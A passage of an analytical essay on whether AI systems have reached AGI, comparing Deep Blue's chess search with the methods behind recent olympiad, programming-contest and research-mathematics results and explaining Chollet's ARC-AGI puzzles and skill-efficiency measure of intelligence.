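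The essay argues that critics who give up on a test should explain what it failed to measure and then name a new test that could prove them wrong. Its example is Chollet's ARC-AGI. He published the first version in 2019, along with a theory of intelligence. The best systems then scored around 5 per cent. The second version put more weight on combining rules, and the third on exploring and planning. Machines were still bad at both versions when they came out.

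It would also help if critics said beforehand what they would concede. When the essay appeared, leading models scored below half a per cent on the third version. By September 2026, according to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. That is reasonable for a test meant to measure progress, but it lets a skeptic dismiss the result. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage committed themselves further by proposing ten very different tasks and specifying that a system which completed at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

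Marcus's comments on mathematics are harder to classify. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, discounted AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of them had stayed open through obscurity, not depth. The Riemann hypothesis, however, had been famous and unproved since the nineteenth century. After Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, Marcus discounted the result for other reasons, such as the human guidance and computer checking behind it. His overall standard, flexible and reliable ability across many kinds of work, did not change. But he would have been more persuasive if he had acknowledged that his objection about obscurity no longer applied.

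### The case that AGI has already arrived

Moving the goalposts can also mean lowering the standard for AGI so that existing systems meet it. Critics have made this charge against almost every argument that AGI already exists, beginning with the best-known early one, from October 2023.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig classed Deep Blue, which "only played chess", as narrow, along with a 1970s program that only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. They counted a system as narrow if it performed a set of tasks that its engineers had chosen and trained it for, even if there were several. By that definition, AlphaZero would also be narrow, although it played three games. They argued that the language models of 2023 were general in five respects: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they could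 handle, the languages they used, and their ability to take instructions.

The most important difference from chess machines is that language models can take instructions. A user can describe a new task, or give a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it with no further training. One example is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters. No engineer had prepared the model for that task, and Deep Blue couldn't have accepted the request.

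The essay conceded more to skeptics than its title suggests. It warned that companies often tune a model to the exact types of question in a professional exam, so a pass doesn't make the model a lawyer or a doctor. It noted that chess and integral calculus had turned out to be easy even for old rule-based AI, while manual labour was still hard. It never treated skill at games as a sign of generality, so the chess precedent isn't a counterexample to its argument. It also held that a good test should be enough by itself, without further demands about how a system works inside, and that people should amend any test that isn't, which implies they were right to give up on chess as a test.

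In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023), writing with Davis, called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". The year before, Marcus had drawn up criteria for AGI after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the researchers behind the term. The criteria included reliability, and the models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or even follow the rules of chess. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, he agreed that the essay had lowered the standard for AGI.

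The reply's multiplication example is long out of date, but another of its arguments doesn't depend on what models could do that year. Engineers developed graphics processors for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. Nobody thinks this makes a graphics processor intelligent, so being useful beyond its original purpose can't be enough for intelligence. That is correct, but someone has to write a program for each new use of a graphics processor, while a language model can take on a new task from a description alone, which is the ability Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had stressed.

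Agüera y Arcas has since refined his argument. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas accepts that language models, like chess engines, learn a single task, in their case predicting the next word. But he thinks this task is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

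This claim closely resembles what Hofstadter believed about chess in 1979, and by itself it deserves the same suspicion. Evidence from humans doesn't support it much either. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess, so in humans reasoning can survive the loss of language. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models. His claim has one great advantage over Hofstadter's, because anyone can test it. A user can give a language model almost any task that can be put into words and see how it does, whereas nobody could ask Deep Blue to talk about poetry.

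Musser interviewed two other pioneers of AGI research, who were not convinced. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Goertzel, who had been using GPT-6 Astra, found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

### The *Nature* comment and its critics

The fullest recent argument that language models are unlike chess machines is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their example of a machine without it is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at one thing, as Deep Blue was. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence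 by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

They treat no single test as decisive but hold that evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, of the University of California, San Diego, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal olympiad performance, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judged that the leading language models had already met the first two levels. Because a medal is only one item on their long list, the chess precedent is much less effective against their argument than against a claim based on the medal alone.

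The earlier calculation shows when such a list is convincing. If the chance that a system is general again starts at 10 per cent, and a general system passes any one test 90 per cent of the time and a narrow one 50 per cent, one pass raises that chance to 17 per cent. Five passes raise it to about 68 per cent, because a general system passes all five 59 per cent of the time and a narrow one only 3 per cent.

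That assumes a narrow system's results are independent, like coin tosses. But a company that knows the five tests in advance can train one model for all of them. If a collection of separately trained skills would pass the whole set half the time, there is only about a 12 per cent chance that a system that passes all five is general. So passing a long list of famous exams may be weak evidence of generality, and success on tasks that nobody prepared the model for is much stronger evidence.

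The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the comparison with people, arguing in a discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that good answers don't guarantee intelligence even in principle. He pointed out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible messages of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin added that language models prove an unintelligent system with mostly good answers can be far smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

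His argument about evidence was more persuasive. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know their answers come from brains like ours. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people make convincing imitations. Asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person is therefore not necessarily prejudice. Chollet made much the same point about chess. The argument justifies a stricter standard for machines, but not one that no amount of good work could meet.

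Chen and colleagues use a chess example when they discuss how much more data a language model needs than a child. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but Deep Blue also played as well as Kasparov, and the lesson of 1997 was that equal skill at chess doesn't mean equal intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which makes the faster learner more intelligent, other things being equal, so the example works only for readers who already think that speed of learning doesn't matter.

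Quattrociocchi and colleagues objected that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then do the same with new pictures, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. The three critics also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident answers. This difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model's judgement. But the researchers found it by observing behaviour in unclear cases, so it is more an argument for more thorough tests than against judging by behaviour.

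Some of the dispute is about words. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse critics of human-centred bias for requiring control of a body, which humans have. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to the term "AGI". The AI safety researcher Abram Demski defends a simpler usage. He argues that researchers used "AGI" to distinguish their work from narrow AI, and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was AGI because it was definitely not narrow. In his view, denying this is moving the goalposts.

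By Demski's definition, the question was settled years ago, without the need for an olympiad medal. Most people who announce AGI now seem to mean something grander, but they rarely say what. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term. A claim this vague is as hard to refute as the skeptics' shifting conditions that Aaronson complained about.

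## How the olympiad and coding-contest results were obtained

When Marcus called the Riemann proof a special-purpose use of brute force, he implied that recent systems get their results much as Deep Blue did. This is nearly right for AlphaProof. The other systems also rely on heavy computation, but they get their candidate steps from a very different source.

### AlphaProof, a chess program for proofs

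DeepMind's AlphaProof earned most of the points in the silver-medal score at the 2024 mathematical olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they turned proving theorems into a game modelled on AlphaZero's.

Someone who writes a proof in Lean starts with a goal and types commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. For example, one tactic splits the goal "*P* and *Q*" into two goals, *P* and *Q*. In AlphaProof's game, the open goals are the position and a tactic is a move. The game ends in success when no goals remain, and AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

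AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate how many more the proof will take. A tree search tries the suggestions, Lean rejects the illegal ones, and the search spends most of its effort on the branches with the best estimates. The scoring also resembles that of a chess program, which values a move by the opponent's best reply. When a goal is split into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it values the split by its hardest part.

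The estimate is necessary because Lean can check whether a step is legal but not whether it helps complete the proof. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and half of the network's suggestions are good. A complete attempt will succeed about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If AlphaProof could identify good steps immediately, it would need only about 40 suggestions. Its estimate identifies them imperfectly, as Deep Blue's scoring formula did with chess moves.

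Proofs also differ from chess in ways that made AlphaProof harder to build. A chess program can list all 35 or so legal moves in a position, but tactics are pieces of text, and there are infinitely many possible ones, so the network has to generate promising ones. A proof also has no opponent, so AlphaProof couldn't learn by playing against itself from one starting position and instead needed an enormous supply of problems. A language model based on Google's Gemini turned about a million problems in ordinary prose into some 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

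Before attempting any of these, the network had trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in mathlib. The main round of reinforcement learning then used as much computation as 4,000 of Google's AI chips provide in 20 days.

More search improved AlphaProof's results, but slowly. On past olympiad problems other than geometry, it solved 33.2 per cent with two minutes of one chip's time per problem and 43.7 per cent with 12 hours, 360 times as much. It improved more by generating variants of a problem it had not solved, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on them. This raised the figure to 53.9 per cent with 50 chip-days per problem and 58.3 per cent with 500. Each of the three problems AlphaProof solved at the 2024 olympiad took two to three days of this training.

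Training also produced gains that search alone couldn't. The finished network solved about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search, while earlier versions of it didn't reach that level even with far more. AlphaZero had likewise differed from Deep Blue by evaluating chess positions better and searching fewer of them.

AlphaProof's range is wider than a chess program's, because Lean can express many kinds of mathematical problems, but it is still narrow. It solved roughly three-quarters of the past olympiad problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. DeepMind used another system for geometry. When a question asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that olympiad problems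 draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research keeps adding new ones. The claim that AI won an olympiad medal the way Deep Blue won at chess is a fair description of AlphaProof.

### The gold medals of 2025

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered language models that wrote their proofs in prose. Each model solved five problems, worth seven points each, and scored 35 out of 42. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow, according to Dawn (2025). OpenAI instead had three former olympiad winners mark its model's proofs. The model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without internet access, code or other tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

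When AlphaProof tried an invalid step, Lean could reject it immediately. OpenAI's model had no external way to check its steps during the exam, so it lacked this part of the chess mechanism.

Google disclosed some of its method. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company's description. The model used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. Although it was a general model, Google had prepared it extensively for mathematics, training it on theorem-proving data with new reinforcement learning techniques and giving it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

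OpenAI put less emphasis on preparation. Its researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the core team of three spent two months on the final sprint. One of the three, Sheryl Hsu, told Scientific American that they had increased the model's thinking time to hours, with "surprising gains".

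OpenAI didn't say how it graded proofs during training, whether several copies of the model worked together, or what the computation cost. The grading method matters most for the comparison with chess, because a prose proof has no mechanical test of success like checkmate or verification in Lean. If OpenAI found a method that also works for essays or legal arguments, the medal is much stronger evidence of general ability than if the method depends on some feature of mathematics.

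A specialised system also reached gold level at the same olympiad. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a program from Harmonic that searches for proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof does, and uses informal reasoning to propose intermediate results. The program solved the same five problems. So the chance that a narrow system would pass, *n* in the earlier calculation, was high in 2025 too.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability even in mathematics. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth, which neither model solved, at 50. In May 2025, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. By bad luck, the 2025 olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability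 would have shown.

Epoch AI also read the proofs and found that on three of the five problems, the models took the same straightforward approach as people. On the easiest problem, Chen needed one sentence to say that removing a line of points along the side of a triangle leaves a smaller case of the same problem. The models proved this with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they lacked spatial intuition. Neither approach much resembles that of Deep Blue, which examined billions of positions without producing explanations for its moves. However, a finished proof doesn't show how many bad ideas the model discarded.

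Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since they had one submission per problem and the five proofs contained no logical gap. This reliability matters more to the chess comparison than the complaint about difficulty, because a machine that can tell a valid prose proof from a nearly valid one has something like an evaluation function for work that nobody has reduced to rules.

The testing group MathArena showed how useful that judgement can be by giving the same problems to models that were already public. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. This took ten to a hundred times as much computation and improved the results considerably. The procedure is certainly search, but the model itself both generated and evaluated the solutions.

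In July 2026, models closed the gap that Epoch AI had pointed out. Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu each reported full marks on that year's olympiad problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same.

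### Many attempts and a way to recognise the right one

Programming contests show more clearly what search adds, because researchers published how their systems chose among attempts. Suppose a model has probability *p* of writing a correct program each time it tries. The chance that at least one of *k* independent tries is correct is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 100 tries and more than 99 per cent with 500. Repeated tries could therefore, in principle, produce much of what looks like brilliance.

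Repeated sampling works only if something can recognise the correct program and *p* is not too small. At *p* = 0.01, 100 tries produce on average one correct program and 99 wrong ones, so something has to pick out the correct one. If *p* is one in a trillion, a million tries raise the chance of success only to one in a million. Deep Blue did not have the second problem, because a complete list of legal moves always includes the best one. A language model's attempts include a good answer only if the model is able to write one, so repeated sampling magnifies an ability the model already has.

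DeepMind's AlphaCode, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), was the first well-known system to depend on this method. For each problem, it wrote up to a million programs and ran them on the few worked examples included with the problem, which eliminated about 99 per cent. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on new inputs and submitted ten, from different groups. On the contest site Codeforces, it placed about halfway down the field. Of the recent milestones, this one comes closest to brute force, although the programs were far from random text because they came from a model trained on human code.

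OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company prepared its reasoning model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained the model further on programming and added a strategy designed by its engineers. The new system, o1-ioi, split each problem into its subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then grouped and scored the programs to choose the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. It got 213 points, which put it in the middle of the field. When OpenAI let it make 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The system had therefore written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but its selection method had missed some of them.

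A newer model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit and without the engineers' strategy. It still wrote about a thousand programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the ones that had taken the most reasoning. The model also checked its work by writing a slow, simple program that was easy to get right and comparing its output with that of the fast program intended for submission. OpenAI's engineers hadn't built in this check, which emerged during reinforcement learning.

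Deep Blue's engineers supplied all of its judgement, whereas o3, a general model, did better once its engineers stopped supplying theirs. o3 can check its own work by running both programs and comparing the results, but it can't check a sales pitch or a diagnosis this way.

OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose reasoning models in the 2025 IOI and said it had trained none of them for the contest. They scored about 533 of 600 points, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. At the ICPC world finals for university students that September, OpenAI's systems solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. GPT-5, which was already commercially available, produced 11 of the solutions, and an experimental model produced the last. Google's Gemini solved 10. On hard problems, several Gemini agents each proposed, ran, tested and revised a program.

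Tworek added that a single reinforcement learning system had produced the 2025 olympiad model, a general computer-using agent, and a program that lost narrowly to one human in another coding contest. A shared training system is weaker evidence of generality than a shared model, but it still sets these programs apart from Deep Blue, which engineers could never have trained for an unrelated task such as booking a flight.

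### Thinking longer, practising more

The idea of giving language models more time to think comes partly from games. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, Brown begins with poker, where research groups had competed for years mostly by building bigger programs. In 2015 his team at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is a forced opening bet). The team then built Libratus, a program that worked out its play during the hand and comfortably beat four professionals in 2017.

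Search made an even larger difference in Brown's example from Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero and 3,055 for its network without search. Elo predicts results from differences in rating, and a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

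Brown then asks in the lecture whether there is a general way to give language models the same advantage. Majority voting was an early attempt. A model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent, but the gains stop before 100 samples because further votes change nothing once it is clear which answer is most common. A checker does much better, as the sampling formula explains, because it needs only one correct answer among the attempts, while a vote needs the correct answer to be more common than any other.

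The results came from training models to write longer chains of reasoning, in which each step can build on or correct earlier ones. Brown says that o1 reasoned for seconds, o3 for minutes and the 2025 olympiad model for hours, and that systems built around newer models run for days or weeks. He considers many parallel attempts faster but less efficient than longer reasoning, which makes sense, since errors found in one independent attempt don't help the others.

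He ends with a remark by the AI researcher Richard Sutton that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows. On this view, an olympiad model is related to Deep Blue, but that doesn't make it narrow. Deep Blue's scoring formula, not its search, tied it to chess, and a language model has no equivalent of that formula.

Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning contributes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The models with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts, the models without it caught up and often solved more.

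A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. An untrained model has a 0.01 probability of solving any problem on each try. Training raises that probability to 0.5 on 80 per cent of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one try per problem, the trained model solves about 40 per cent of them and the untrained model about 1 per cent. After a thousand tries per problem, the trained model has still solved only 80 per cent, while the untrained model has solved nearly all of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made models quicker to find answers they could already reach.

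Others disagreed. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that models without this training often reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, especially when given many attempts. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

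The finding by Yue and colleagues, which people often take as a point against language models, partly favours them in the comparison with chess. AlphaZero began with random play and gained all its skill from practice at one game. If practice only brings out what a language model has already absorbed from a vast range of text, its skill at proofs has a much broader source than AlphaZero's skill at chess. If practice creates new abilities, as the *ProRL* results suggest, those abilities may be confined to what the model practised.

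All three studies used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The distinction also means little for very hard problems, because a model that would find a proof once in a trillion tries is practically unable to find it.

### From contest problems to research

Contest problems have known solutions a few pages long, but research problems may have none, and a system that solves a problem with no known solution can't be reproducing a worked answer. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026, a mathematician compared it to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. The comparison fits the scale of the effort better than the way the agents worked.

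The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can, under the standard equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, showed that it can. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the cost at several million dollars.

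Together, the agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, or nearly 500 for every token. By that measure, the agents relied much less on brute force. But they used more computation in total, because each token requires a pass through a huge neural network. The computing power therefore went mainly into producing each step, and far less of it into trying every alternative.

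OpenAI staff directed the work roughly as the head of a laboratory would, but they didn't supply the mathematics. They told some groups of agents to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations always have smooth solutions and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also had Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Brown said the company hadn't expected to solve any of the Millennium problems it tried, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

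Earlier human work narrowed the search much more. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their construction still needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the agents removed that defect. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used the same approach, with help from several AI models, to solve closely related problems, and that they announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions with Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

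By OpenAI's account, the agents finished the proof before Lean checked any of it. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours, and Lean confirmed it. AlphaProof had instead used Lean to accept or reject each step as it searched for a proof.

Most of OpenAI's other results needed far fewer than 10,000 agents. In spring 2026 one of its models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model not tailored to search through proof strategies. Ten more results followed in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company's system produced all the mathematical arguments, while people helped with the manuscripts and the Lean versions.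 The tokens for the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz calls this fantastic value but adds that the price should include some other costs.

The release of 6 October was far larger, with 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) both confirm this count. News reports gave different totals because some counted papers and others counted problems. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent.

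According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The typical result therefore involved neither a vast search nor step-by-step human guidance. One exception was a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, stay out of a quarter of the region where they might have been. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure.

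There was some selection, however, because OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and it made progress on roughly one in eleven. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about eleven times the quoted figure. This is repeated sampling across problems instead of within one, and it is harmless as long as the company reports the number of attempts, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the wording helped.

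Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a blind search might find because one example is enough to disprove a claim. Most of the rest were general proofs, for which trying cases one after another doesn't work.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November involved much more human guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler setting and guided the work toward another in which he thought he could combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't said how much of Anthropic's computing power the work took.

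Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than people had ever written in the language. Nobody could have read it all, so the proof's acceptance depended on Lean in a way that acceptance of the 2025 olympiad proofs did not. Marcus was right to stress this, but the ideas came from Alpöge and a general-purpose language model.

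### The mechanisms compared

Every system in the table performs better with more computation, and most used a reliable checker at some stage. They differ from Deep Blue mainly in the source of their candidate steps and in whether that source has other uses.

| System | Source of candidate steps | Evaluation along the way | Checker | Gain from more computation | Range of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
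| Deep Blue (1997) | complete list of legal moves | handmade scoring formula | rules of chess | deeper search | chess |
| AlphaCode (2022) | language model trained on code | worked examples, then grouping by behaviour | the contest's hidden tests | more programs to choose from | short programs |
| AlphaProof (2024) | network trained on code and mathematics | learned estimate of steps remaining | Lean, at every step | 33 to 44 per cent from 360 times more search; 58 per cent with practice on variants | problems stated in Lean |
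| o3 on the 2024 IOI problems | general language model | its own reasoning and test programs | the contest's hidden tests | longer reasoning and about 1,000 attempts per problem | most tasks in text |
| OpenAI and Google olympiad models (2025) | general language models, with some extra training | the model's own judgement | human graders, after the exam | "surprising gains" from hours of thinking (OpenAI) | broad in design; the OpenAI version was experimental |
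| Navier–Stokes agents (2026) | about 10,000 copies of a general model | messages between agents; staff redirected groups | Lean, after the proof | from about 100 agents on Euler to 10,000 | broad in design; unreleased |
| Riemann proof (2026) | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge's guidance and Claude's reasoning | Lean | undisclosed | Claude handles most tasks in text; the proof tools serve only mathematics |

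## Abstraction puzzles as a test that narrow skill should not pass

Judging a milestone by its mechanism works only when developers disclose the mechanism, and OpenAI and Google have disclosed theirs only in part. In 2019, Chollet proposed a test that narrow systems were meant to fail whatever method their builders used, so that a pass would be evidence of general ability even to people who knew nothing about the system. In the terms of the earlier calculation, he was trying to bring *n*, the chance that a narrow system passes, close to zero.

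### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can reach any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying training data. His extreme example is a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of video-game situations and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the closest match. With unlimited data, the program could play any video game expertly, but it could handle almost nothing new.

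Real systems can have a milder form of the same weakness. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

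and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. The terms other than skill are amounts of information, expressed as a share of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, and a slow learner that needs the same lesson twice is charged for it twice. Generalisation difficulty is the share that the system could find neither in its starting knowledge nor in the simplest program that handles all its training examples.

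Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 of experience, so it scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 0.9 and scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, so by this measure it is half as intelligent on the task, though it performs just as well. Deep Blue scores about zero at chess because its engineers built nearly the whole solution into it, leaving it almost nothing to generalise.

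Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does something. The formula counts only knowledge that bears on the task, so a model's familiarity with French cooking would barely lower its score on puzzles, while practice on a million similar puzzles would lower it a great deal. Outsiders seldom know how much of that practice a language model has had, so the formula doesn't settle how such models should be rated.

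### One puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), is meant to limit the role of priors and experience instead of calculating them. It had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair, and then a new input. The solver has to draw the matching output exactly, in at most three tries. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols, not even arrows. They assume only what psychologists think people know from infancy, for example that objects hold together, small numbers can be compared, and shapes have an inside and an outside.

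Here is a made-up puzzle of the same kind, in which numbers stand for colours and 0 is the background:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 2 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 3 0
0 0 0  →  0 2 0      5 0 0  →  5 0 0      0 0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     5 0 0      7 0 0 0

0 0 0 0
```

Several rules fit the first example. The solver might fill the middle column, fill whichever column contains a colour, or extend the coloured cell down to the bottom edge. Only the last rule fits the second example, where the colour is in the left column and the cell above it stays empty. In the test grid, the 3 therefore extends down through all four rows and the 7 through the last two. The answer, row by row, is 0030, 0030, 7030, 7030.

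Most people would see this in seconds from two examples, even though the test grid has a new size, new colours and two coloured cells instead of one. Chollet gave the real puzzles to three people with high IQs, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. When researchers at New York University later tested ordinary volunteers, they solved about 64 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles on average. The claim that humans can solve everything in ARC is therefore true only of people collectively.

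### From program search to o3

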